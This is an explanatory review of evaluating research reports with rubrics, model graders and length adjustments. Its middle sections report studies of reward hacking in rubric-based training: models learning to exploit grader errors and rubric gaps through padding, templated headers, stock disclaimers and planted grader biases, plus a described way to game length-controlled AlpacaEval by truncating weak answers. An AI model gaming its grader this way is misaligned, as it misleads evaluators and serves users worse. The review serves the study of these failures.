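Experts often disagree about which of two research reports is better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, four of them in computer science, ranked reports from six systems on computer science questions. They ranked three reports at a time and usually took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts ranked every set and gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. Since a verdict could be a win for either report or a tie, chance alone would produce agreement on at least a third.

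The 55.0% agreement rate counts a pair as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit for these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if all the remaining 45% of pairs earned it. The 82.9% would make sense if these cases received full credit, which would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

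The experts agreed more often when the reports differed clearly in quality. They agreed 73.1% of the time on pairs from the systems they ranked highest and lowest overall, and 55.3% of the time on pairs from the two highest-ranked systems.

The experts also had different ideas of a good report. They rated separate qualities as well as giving an overall ranking. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to relevance and whether citations supported the claims. A larger panel would produce a steadier average, but it would still combine different standards.

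A model grader may agree with people partly because it shares their biases, so high agreement doesn't show that it is unbiased. The benchmark's model-based score matched an expert's verdict on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other. On pairs where the experts agreed, the score matched their verdict 62.4% of the time. Low agreement between a model grader and people may therefore partly reflect disagreement among the people.

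People's overall preferences are a particularly poor check on a rubric that tests whether a report includes certain content. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare another 60 pairs of reports on questions close to their own field, and 75 pairs on questions they had written themselves. The model's coverage score matched the experts' overall preferences on only about 25% of pairs in both tests, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58% and 60%. Developers checking whether a grader measures coverage correctly should ask people to rate coverage rather than choose the report they prefer.

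People don't always prefer the report that earns the most rubric points. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a competition for systems that search for sources and write answers from them. Human assessors compared reports from two systems on 17 topics, and on 13 of them they preferred the reports from the system that covered fewer rubric items overall. This result concerns coverage, not length.

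The assessors could also see the two reports side by side, while each evaluator at NeurIPS saw only one version of a review. Padding is probably easier to notice next to the original, so human graders who score one report at a time, as rubric grading normally requires, may be more easily swayed by padding than those who compare two.

Human ratings have at least one known bias larger than the effect of length. At NeurIPS, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.41 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, a difference two and a half times the effect of padding. The comparison used pairs of reviews that were similar in length and that people other than the authors had rated about equally. A council member who already wants electric buses may likewise overrate a report that recommends them. Hosking and colleagues found that human graders can also miss errors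 in assertive answers. Human ratings therefore need checking for bias before they serve as a standard.

### Formatting remains untested

A brief search of research since 2025 found no controlled trial in which human graders scored the same research report with different formatting. The test of 30 pairs in *Judging the Judges* used short answers and only two people. In a distant parallel from research on essays, one study cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues found that handwriting quality affected grades.

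Hwang and colleagues put all the reports into the same format before experts ranked them, to reduce the influence of style. The study therefore could not test the effect of formatting. The experts ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, fifth of the six systems, whereas the benchmark ranked it second. The researchers suspect that the conversion may have hurt Elicit's reports by changing their intended presentation. However, experts who checked citations in a follow-up study often found Elicit's claims confusing, so the low ranking may have had more to do with the writing than with the layout.

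## What systems learn when they are trained on rubric scores

Training a model on rubric scores can make its answers longer and more complete but worse overall. Several research groups have found this with medical and scientific questions, where the answers are much shorter than deep research reports. But in one medical study, training cut the average length of answers by almost half.

### How the training works

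Developers of several large models, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing training data, as Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report. A common training method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
2. A model grader scores each answer with the rubric for that prompt.
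3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The third step can turn a small advantage into a strong incentive. Suppose a model writes four reports for the council. Three of them earn 8 points, and the fourth earns 9 because it sets out the options in a table. The fourth report's adjusted score is 1.73, and it would be the same if the report had earned 13 points through much better coverage. When the reports' scores are otherwise equal, training encourages a table that adds one point as strongly as better content that adds five.

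Training also repeats this comparison many times. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 12,500 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each, and went through them five times, so each run had about a million graded answers. Someone who reads a few dozen reports may never notice that a grader sometimes accepts a heading in place of a figure. Over a million answers, the grader makes this mistake often, and each time the model becomes a little more likely to write the kind of text that caused it.

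### Learning to exploit the grader's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts and separately on science prompts. In each field they did one run with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers afterwards.

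At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected. The table shows this share for each run, along with the growth in answer length and the change in overall quality. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without seeing the rubric.

| Training run | Grader's agreement with the panel | New credits the whole panel rejected | Growth in length | Change in quality (7-point scale) |
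|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong grader | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak grader | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong grader | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

When the weak grader was used in training, its scores kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. Rejected credits may have increased partly because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements become rare. But that wouldn't explain why the two sets of scores diverged.

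In both fields, training with the weak grader also led to longer answers and a larger drop in quality. This fits the earlier point that a longer text gives a grader more passages to misread. But each setting was run only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The model learned something useful even from the weak grader. Its score on HealthBench, which the researchers didn't use for training, rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then slipped to 27.7%. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

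The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions. About a third of the wrong credits were for requirements that were only partly met, a third for claims that were not stated, and a third for passages that were merely on topic. Larger models also exploited the weak grader. When the researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again rose by about 25 percentage points.

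The panel is a useful check, but its judgments can be wrong. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the strong grader did, with macro F1 scores of about 0.80 in each case.

### Learning to exploit gaps in the rubric

A stronger grader reduced the first problem but left another. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

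The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table shows the averages for the medical test prompts and for HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before training | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
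| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. All three panel models gave lower overall ratings after training, even though they preferred the trained answers when they applied the rubric. Grader error can't easily explain this difference, because the same models made both judgments. The rubric gave credit for completeness and mostly didn't cover the qualities that got worse.

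The declines on HealthBench may have been smaller because the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller declines to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but neither the training nor the panel's ratings used those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the difference.

### Rubric-free judgment is not neutral

The judges' preference for the original model depends partly on their instructions. When judging without a rubric, they had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes judges more likely to prefer shorter answers.

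An experiment by Ryu and colleagues suggests how much such instructions can matter. They compared several trained models with the original model using the same judging prompt as Mahmoud and colleagues, then repeated some of the comparisons with a prompt from another study. One trained model, whose answers were 2.8 times as long as the original's, won 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second.

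Ryu and colleagues left the model trained on ordinary rubric scores out of the second comparison, so it might have lost under both prompts. Still, a figure such as 78.4% measures preference under only one set of instructions. The ratings of separate qualities are more informative, because a reader who cares more about completeness than conciseness can give completeness more weight.

### What the rubrics rewarded

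The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what the grader has to check. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how much of that share the model's answers earned before and after training.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
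|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
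| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. On HealthBench, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. Satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while that of absence criteria barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%.

Scores on disclaimer criteria improved the most, probably because disclaimers are the easiest to supply. The same sentence advising the reader to see a doctor can meet these criteria on many prompts, whereas each specific fact requires knowledge of the condition. Scores on style and format criteria improved less, perhaps because the original model already met more than half of them.

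Some RubricHub criteria explicitly require length and formatting. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. The short answer is one to four years, but the 16 criteria also require a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of two technical names for the injury. Two other criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but a one-sentence answer would fail most of the rubric.

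Rubrics that experts write for a particular report may have fewer requirements of this kind, so the RubricHub results are better evidence of what systems can learn from a poor rubric than of how often rubric training goes wrong.

### Longer answers and more false claims

In the medical training run that used the strong grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The number of factual claims also rose, as did the number of false claims.

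To see which criteria accompanied this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight stages of training. This avoided the pooling problem described earlier, which would have hidden the link between higher scores and false claims.

Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting presence criteria (−0.01). Meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length.

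These figures suggest that answers gained false claims mainly because they made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable. The drop in factual correctness is consistent with this, because the rating scale counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3, so a drop of 0.85 points corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer. Whether an error count is a fair measure depends on the reader's purpose. For a council member who acts on one false figure, it matters little that the other ninety are correct.

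As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't establish a cause. Any two things that both rise during training will be correlated.

### Does the scoring rule cause the growth?

Ryu and colleagues tested this by changing only the scoring rule. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts, once with an ordinary rubric score and once with their own score, which also includes the share of sentences that are necessary and correct.

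| Model | Rubric coverage | Necessary and correct sentences | Average length in characters | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | n/a |
| Trained on the ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Trained on coverage and precision together | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Training on the ordinary rubric score nearly quadrupled the length of answers. If sentences are of similar length, the necessary and correct part of an average answer roughly doubled, while the rest grew about fivefold. Answers reached 9,195 characters, which is probably close to the training limit of 2,000 tokens, so that limit may be the only reason they stopped growing.

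With slightly more weight on coverage, the combined score produced a model that matched the ordinary model's coverage (35.8%) in less than half the length. Score and length had risen together in the ordinary model, but more than half of its text was unnecessary even for earning rubric points. The balance of weights doesn't fully explain the extra length, since giving absence criteria more weight without the precision measure left answers almost as long.

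But cutting length alone may not restore quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that length is "the vehicle, not the cause" of the decline. In its experiments, a variant whose answers were 42% shorter did no better on a measure of appropriateness. A method that groups related criteria into broader requirements, instead of adding up points for each, beat ordinary rubric training when both had the same length limit. It won 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

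The same study found that the prompts and sample answers weren't at fault. The untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness. A model trained to imitate RubricHub's sample answers scored 66.3, while one trained on total rubric points scored 25.3, even with reweighted criteria. A word limit therefore may not fix a system whose reports have become too long, because the shorter reports may contain the same mixture of useful and irrelevant material.

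### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, several biases act at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) isolated them by adding a known bias to the score. One grader scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus if the answer had a particular feature. The researchers could then see whether a 4-billion-parameter model learned to earn the bonus while its normal score stagnated or fell.

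On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model learned to exploit a bonus for a particular output format from about step 301 of training. After training, it scored 27.3 on a related test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. On HealthBench, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because the format was too rare in medical answers for the model to try it often enough. A bias in the grader therefore does harm only if the model happens to produce the rewarded feature.

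Models learned a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, they learned a bias toward certain words at about step 116, and those words had appeared slightly more often in successful answers from the start. They didn't learn the bias toward self-praise, which had appeared less often in successful answers, until about step 478. Wang and colleagues didn't test a bias toward length, but more complete answers are usually longer, so this pattern suggests that models would learn one easily. The study also doesn't show the effect of confident wording, because its "tone" bias rewards phrases of blessing.

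### Changing the rubric during training

If a model exploits a rubric because the rubric never changes, varying it should help. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They scored all the answers to a given prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remained comparable. With the council's rubric, the point for a table would be available in only some steps, so adding a table would raise the score less reliably.

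The training grader was GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an independent measure of quality. Both models graded the same answers to medical and science questions whose rubrics were not used in training. A lenient grader would give higher scores from the start, so the warning sign is a gap between the two models' scores that grows during training.

Without dropout, the gap on medical questions grew from 29 percentage points to as much as 44. The stronger grader's score peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table shows average results from steps 400 to 600 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

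| Questions | Criteria left out | Stronger grader's score | Gap between the graders | Score on the training rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 98.0% |
| Medical | About half | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 97.6% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 94.8% |
| Science | About half | 57.4% | 29.5 points | 95.7% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The benefit on medical questions was small, and most of the gap between the graders remained. For the smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, leaving out half of the criteria slightly widened the gap on medical questions. Nearly every setting had only one training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

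A developer who watched only the scores on the training rubrics would have missed the decline. Those scores were above 94% in all four runs, and on science questions the run with the higher training score happened to be the better one.

Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. With dropout, answers remained more varied. Dropout helped most on criteria that asked for analysis. It raised the stronger grader's pass rate from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria about comparisons, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on criteria about examples. This fits the idea that a fixed rubric encourages a template, since it is easier to fit a list of examples into a template than a sound comparison.

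However, both graders used rubrics, so the gap between them mainly reflects grader error. Dropout makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add missing requirements.

### Training that made answers shorter

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on length. The researchers reduced HealthBench's physician-written criteria to 29 reusable ones and had a model select those relevant to each prompt, 11.5 on average. The table shows average answer length after training on different criteria.

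| Criteria used in training | Average answer |
|---|---|
| No further training | 683 tokens |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 tokens |
| Physicians' criteria for each conversation | 425 tokens |
| Health-SCORE's reusable criteria | 364 tokens |

Models trained on the researchers' reusable criteria did about as well on the physicians' original criteria as models trained directly on those criteria, so the shorter answers weren't simply less complete.

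One difference from the RubricHub runs is that Health-SCORE has a criterion that penalizes long, redundant or overly detailed answers, and another that forbids invented clinical information. All the selected criteria have equal weight, so the length criterion accounts for about 9% of the score when it is selected, more than all of RubricHub's absence criteria combined. However, training on the physicians' criteria, which don't include this general rule, also shortened answers. Some of those criteria must penalize length too, since the researchers derived the rule from them, but it's unclear how many.

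The tasks probably mattered at least as much. They involve health data that the user supplies, such as turning a description of a child's ear infection into a clinical note. In the published example, the original model added examination findings that nobody had reported and suggested extra treatments. The trained model wrote a much shorter note using only the information given, which scored 0.82, compared with −0.25 for the original model's note. In this kind of task, extra content is often invented. A writer preparing a report on electric buses for a council can always add another relevant fact, so that task doesn't limit length in the same way.

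*Health-SCORE* also included the selected criteria in the model's prompt during training, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model without them. Training without the criteria in the prompt can reward a model for including every fact that might earn points. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave their untrained model the medical rubrics, its panel score rose from 25% to 75%, compared with at most 38% after training with the weak grader.

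*Health-SCORE* also used much less training. Its main dataset had 477 conversations, and all the training and evaluation took about 30 hours of processor time. Each of the RubricHub runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used more than 12,000 prompts and about 580 hours on faster processors. A short run gives a model less opportunity to find weaknesses in a rubric, so longer training might have undone some of the improvement.

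No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but there is some evidence that penalties matter. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared ordinary yes-or-no scoring of medical answers with scoring that subtracts credit for incorrect content. Training with the penalty produced the shortest answers of all the variants. It also led to lower training scores (about 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.80) but a higher average on medical tests (51.5, compared with 49.3).

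A model can still exploit a rubric with short answers. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that their model might have learned stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers that are brief. In the RubricHub medical run, scores improved most on the criteria for disclaimers, which take only a sentence.

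## Adjusting scores for length

A length adjustment corrects a score after grading, usually by subtracting points from long texts and adding points to short ones. This can change which system ranks first. But the correction varies widely between benchmarks, and developers have fitted it to answers of at most a few hundred words, so it gives absurd results when applied to a long report.

### Estimating what length is worth

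The simplest adjustment needs two numbers:

adjusted score = score − coefficient × (length − reference length)

A text of the reference length keeps its score. The coefficient is the number of points subtracted for each extra character. Suppose the council's rubric had a reference length of 10,000 characters and a coefficient of one point per 1,000 characters. A report of 15,000 characters that scored 70 out of 100 would drop to 65, and one of 7,000 characters that scored 64 would rise to 67.

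The benchmark correlations described earlier are a poor basis for the coefficient because none of them compares longer and shorter answers by the same system to the same question. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has two kinds of open-ended task. Standardized scenarios state a clinical question and give the information needed to answer it, while real-world scenarios give a complete laboratory report and leave the model to identify the problem. A model grader checks answers against criteria written by physicians. The score is the share of available points earned, or zero if the answer contains any safety-critical error.

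The researchers randomly selected a third of the tasks (284 standardized and 122 real-world). DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered each task three times, with prompts that asked for a concise but complete interpretation, simply an interpretation, or a detailed one. DeepSeek's median answer grew from 506 characters with the concise prompt to 1,905 with the detailed one, and Qwen's grew from 824 to 2,519. The answers are in Chinese, so 1,000 characters hold far more content than they would in English.

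For each model and kind of task, Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to three data points, one per prompt, each giving the average length and average score under that prompt. The table shows how many points out of 100 the score rose per 1,000 characters, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Standardized scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
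| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

The four slopes average 5.75 points, or 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for a detailed answer instead of a concise one therefore raised each model's score by roughly 8 or 9 points, which is a lot on a benchmark where DeepSeek scored 31 on the open-ended tasks.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length. A model asked for detail adds findings and recommendations, some of which the rubric requires. The grader also matched the majority verdict of three physicians about as well as individual physicians matched their colleagues (macro F1 of 0.93 for the grader and 0.90 for the physicians), although this check covered only DeepSeek's answers to real-world scenarios. Much of the rise in scores therefore probably comes from requirements that the longer answers met. The slope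 measures what models gain by elaborating, not how much padding inflates a score, so an adjustment based on it also removes points that an answer deserved.

### What the adjustment did to the rankings

Zhao and colleagues applied the average slope to ten systems. The reference was the median answer length for each kind of task, 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. The table combines both kinds.

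| System | Average length in characters | Score (rank) | Adjusted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,261 | 52.6 (1) | 53.1 (1) |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 40.2 (2) | 38.5 (3) |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 39.7 (3) | 41.1 (2) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 35.9 (4) | 31.8 (7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 889 | 34.5 (5) | 37.1 (4) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,776 | 33.8 (6) | 31.9 (6) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,045 | 32.5 (7) | 34.1 (5) |
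| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 1,594 | 30.7 (8) | 29.5 (9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August) | 1,018 | 28.8 (9) | 30.0 (8) |
| Spark X2 | 1,400 | 24.0 (10) | 24.2 (10) |

The paper reports separate rankings for each kind of task, and adjusting for length hardly changed them. The order for real-world scenarios stayed the same, and for standardized scenarios the rank correlation between the original and adjusted orders was 0.93. When the tasks are combined, the correlation is about 0.89, and Doubao, which wrote the longest answers, falls from fourth place to seventh.

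The adjustment moved no system by more than about four points, so it could reorder systems with similar scores but not erase Baichuan's 12-point lead. Some of the changes in ranking don't depend on the exact coefficient. On standardized scenarios, Doubao led Kimi by only 1.1 points before the adjustment, with answers more than twice as long, and a coefficient a sixth as large would still have put Kimi ahead.

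Other changes are less certain because the two models' slopes on standardized scenarios differ by almost a factor of two, and nobody measured the slope for the other eight systems. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

The formula would also give 9.9 points to a blank answer to a real-world scenario, because the answer makes no safety-critical error and is 1,730 characters below the reference length. Spark X2 averaged only 18.2 on those tasks before adjustment. A benchmark that gives credit for brevity should therefore limit the credit or require a minimum score first.

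### OpenAI's rule for HealthBench

OpenAI uses the same kind of adjustment for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks that clinicians wrote. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule for HealthBench Professional is

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an answer of 3,000 characters loses 2.94 points out of 100, and one of 1,000 characters gains 2.94. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. It says it adjusts scores because longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and because unnecessary length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. It also accepts that a longer answer can be better when it adds valuable information.

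OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still used the rule. The table combines results from both documents for the original HealthBench, where the coefficient is about twice as large, at 5.98 points per 1,000 characters.

| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
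| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before adjustment and the lowest after it. GPT-6 Astra scores 6.2 points below GPT-5 before adjustment and 0.6 points above it afterwards, so the adjustment determines whether the newer model counts as an improvement on this benchmark. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional more informative for current models. On that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than the four other OpenAI models in the comparison, both before and after adjustment.

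The adjustment can also reverse the order of models from different companies. On HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5-mini as the grader and neither model using extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.94 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.36. After the adjustment, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.08.

The sizes of the deductions imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,460 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,120. At those lengths, the two models would tie if the coefficient were about 2.4 points per 1,000 characters. The actual coefficient is 2.94, only about a quarter higher, and in Med Evidence Bench the estimated slope varied between models by more than that. OpenAI also estimated its coefficient on its own models, and Claude may gain more or less from writing at length than they do. The safest conclusion is that Claude met more of the criteria with longer answers.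 The adjusted scores don't establish which model's answers a clinician would find more useful.

### Why the rule doesn't work for long reports

A report of 30,000 characters, or about 4,500 words, is 28,000 characters over the 2,000-character reference length. The HealthBench Professional rule would deduct 82 points from its score, so a report that earned a perfect 100 would end up with 18. The deduction would be different under the coefficients OpenAI uses for other HealthBench benchmarks.

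| Benchmark | Deduction per 1,000 characters | Deduction for a 30,000-character report |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.40 points | 11 points |
| HealthBench Professional | 2.94 points | 82 points |
| HealthBench | 5.98 points | 167 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 7.84 points | 220 points |

The coefficients differ by a factor of almost 20, even though all four benchmarks consist of medical conversations. HealthBench Consensus probably has the smallest coefficient because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on it, so longer answers cannot raise the score much.

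The HealthBench Professional rule would penalize the reports in ResearchRubrics just as heavily. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, or roughly 50,000 characters, and would lose about 141 points, taking their average score from 67.7 to −73. Perplexity's averaged about 1,800 words and would lose about 30 points, taking their average from 56.6 to 27. The adjustment would then mostly rank systems by how little they write.

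A straight line that fits the effect of length over a narrow range can be badly wrong outside it. In the earlier illustration with ten criteria, a report of two paragraphs earned about 1.0 point on average and one of six paragraphs about 2.6. A line through those two results rises by 0.42 points per paragraph and predicts 25 points for a report of 60 paragraphs, although the rubric's maximum is ten and the formula behind the illustration gives 9.5. Because each added paragraph raises the score by less as a report gets longer, a per-paragraph deduction that is fair for a short answer is far too large for the fortieth paragraph of a report.

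Rubrics for reports also tend to have many criteria, each worth a small share of the score. If a rubric has 40 equal criteria, meeting one adds 2.5 points. With a penalty of 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, a passage that meets one criterion lowers the score if it is longer than about 850 characters, or 130 words. Comparing the council's plans with the experience of two similar towns could easily take more space than that.

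A usable length adjustment for reports would need its own data. Researchers could ask several systems for reports of perhaps 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 characters on the same questions, then fit a curve to the scores that flattens as length increases. Each task would also need its own reference length, because a narrow question about a bus's winter range needs less space than a full comparison of two bus fleets.

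### Controlling for length with a regression

Benchmarks based on pairwise grading can estimate the effect of length from the comparisons themselves. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, the benchmark described earlier in which a grader chooses between a system's response and a reference response. They modeled the probability that the system wins as

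probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the system is compared with the reference model, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

length coefficient × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

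The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a response is much longer than the reference, further length has almost no effect. The regression estimates a separate length coefficient for each system from its responses. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the probabilities. This estimates how often the system would win if its responses were as long as the references.

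Suppose a system's model term is 0.2, its length term is 0.6 and its instruction term is zero. These add up to 0.8, which corresponds to a win rate of 69%. Without the length term, the win rate is 55%, so the system still looks better than the reference model, but by a much smaller margin.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models for concise or detailed responses. The table shows win rates for three of them.

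| Model | Unadjusted: concise, standard, detailed | Adjusted: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 15.8%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 30.2%, 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 9.2%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 19.3%, 22.0% |

The adjustment worked well for the November version of GPT-4, which also wrote the references. The gap in win rates between its concise and detailed responses shrank from 41 percentage points to 10. For the June version, the gap shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 it grew slightly. The researchers' summary figure is more favorable, with variation falling from 25% to 10%. It measures variation relative to the win rates, which the adjustment raised considerably for these weaker models. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a concise response can leave out something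 useful.

The adjusted ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that the grader favored length more than people did, because if both had valued it equally, removing its effect from the grader's scores should have made the two rankings less alike.

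A regression may not separate the effect of length from the effect of quality when the two are correlated. A developer could exploit this by truncating a model's responses to instructions it handles badly. Those responses would lose, the regression would attribute the losses to their length, and the adjusted win rate would rise. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of the length coefficient to make this harder.

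The same problem can arise without any manipulation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them. If a model always writes long responses, they provide no evidence of how it would do with shorter ones. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers, and Zhao and colleagues later did this with two models.

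Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction, called style control, in 2024. Unlike the other adjustments described here, it covers formatting as well as length, because its regression includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. But the votes come from people, who may prefer headings or lists because they make a response easier to read. Style control shows how models would compare if their responses looked alike, which isn't necessarily the comparison that matters to a reader.

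### An allowance for each relevant fact

Another approach lets a text be longer if it contains more relevant facts. The 2003 Text Retrieval Conference used one for questions that asked for a definition or a short profile, such as who a person was. Assessors marked some of the nuggets (the facts they looked for in an answer) as vital, then scored each answer as follows:

- Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that the answer contains.
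- The allowance is 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget in the answer, vital or not.
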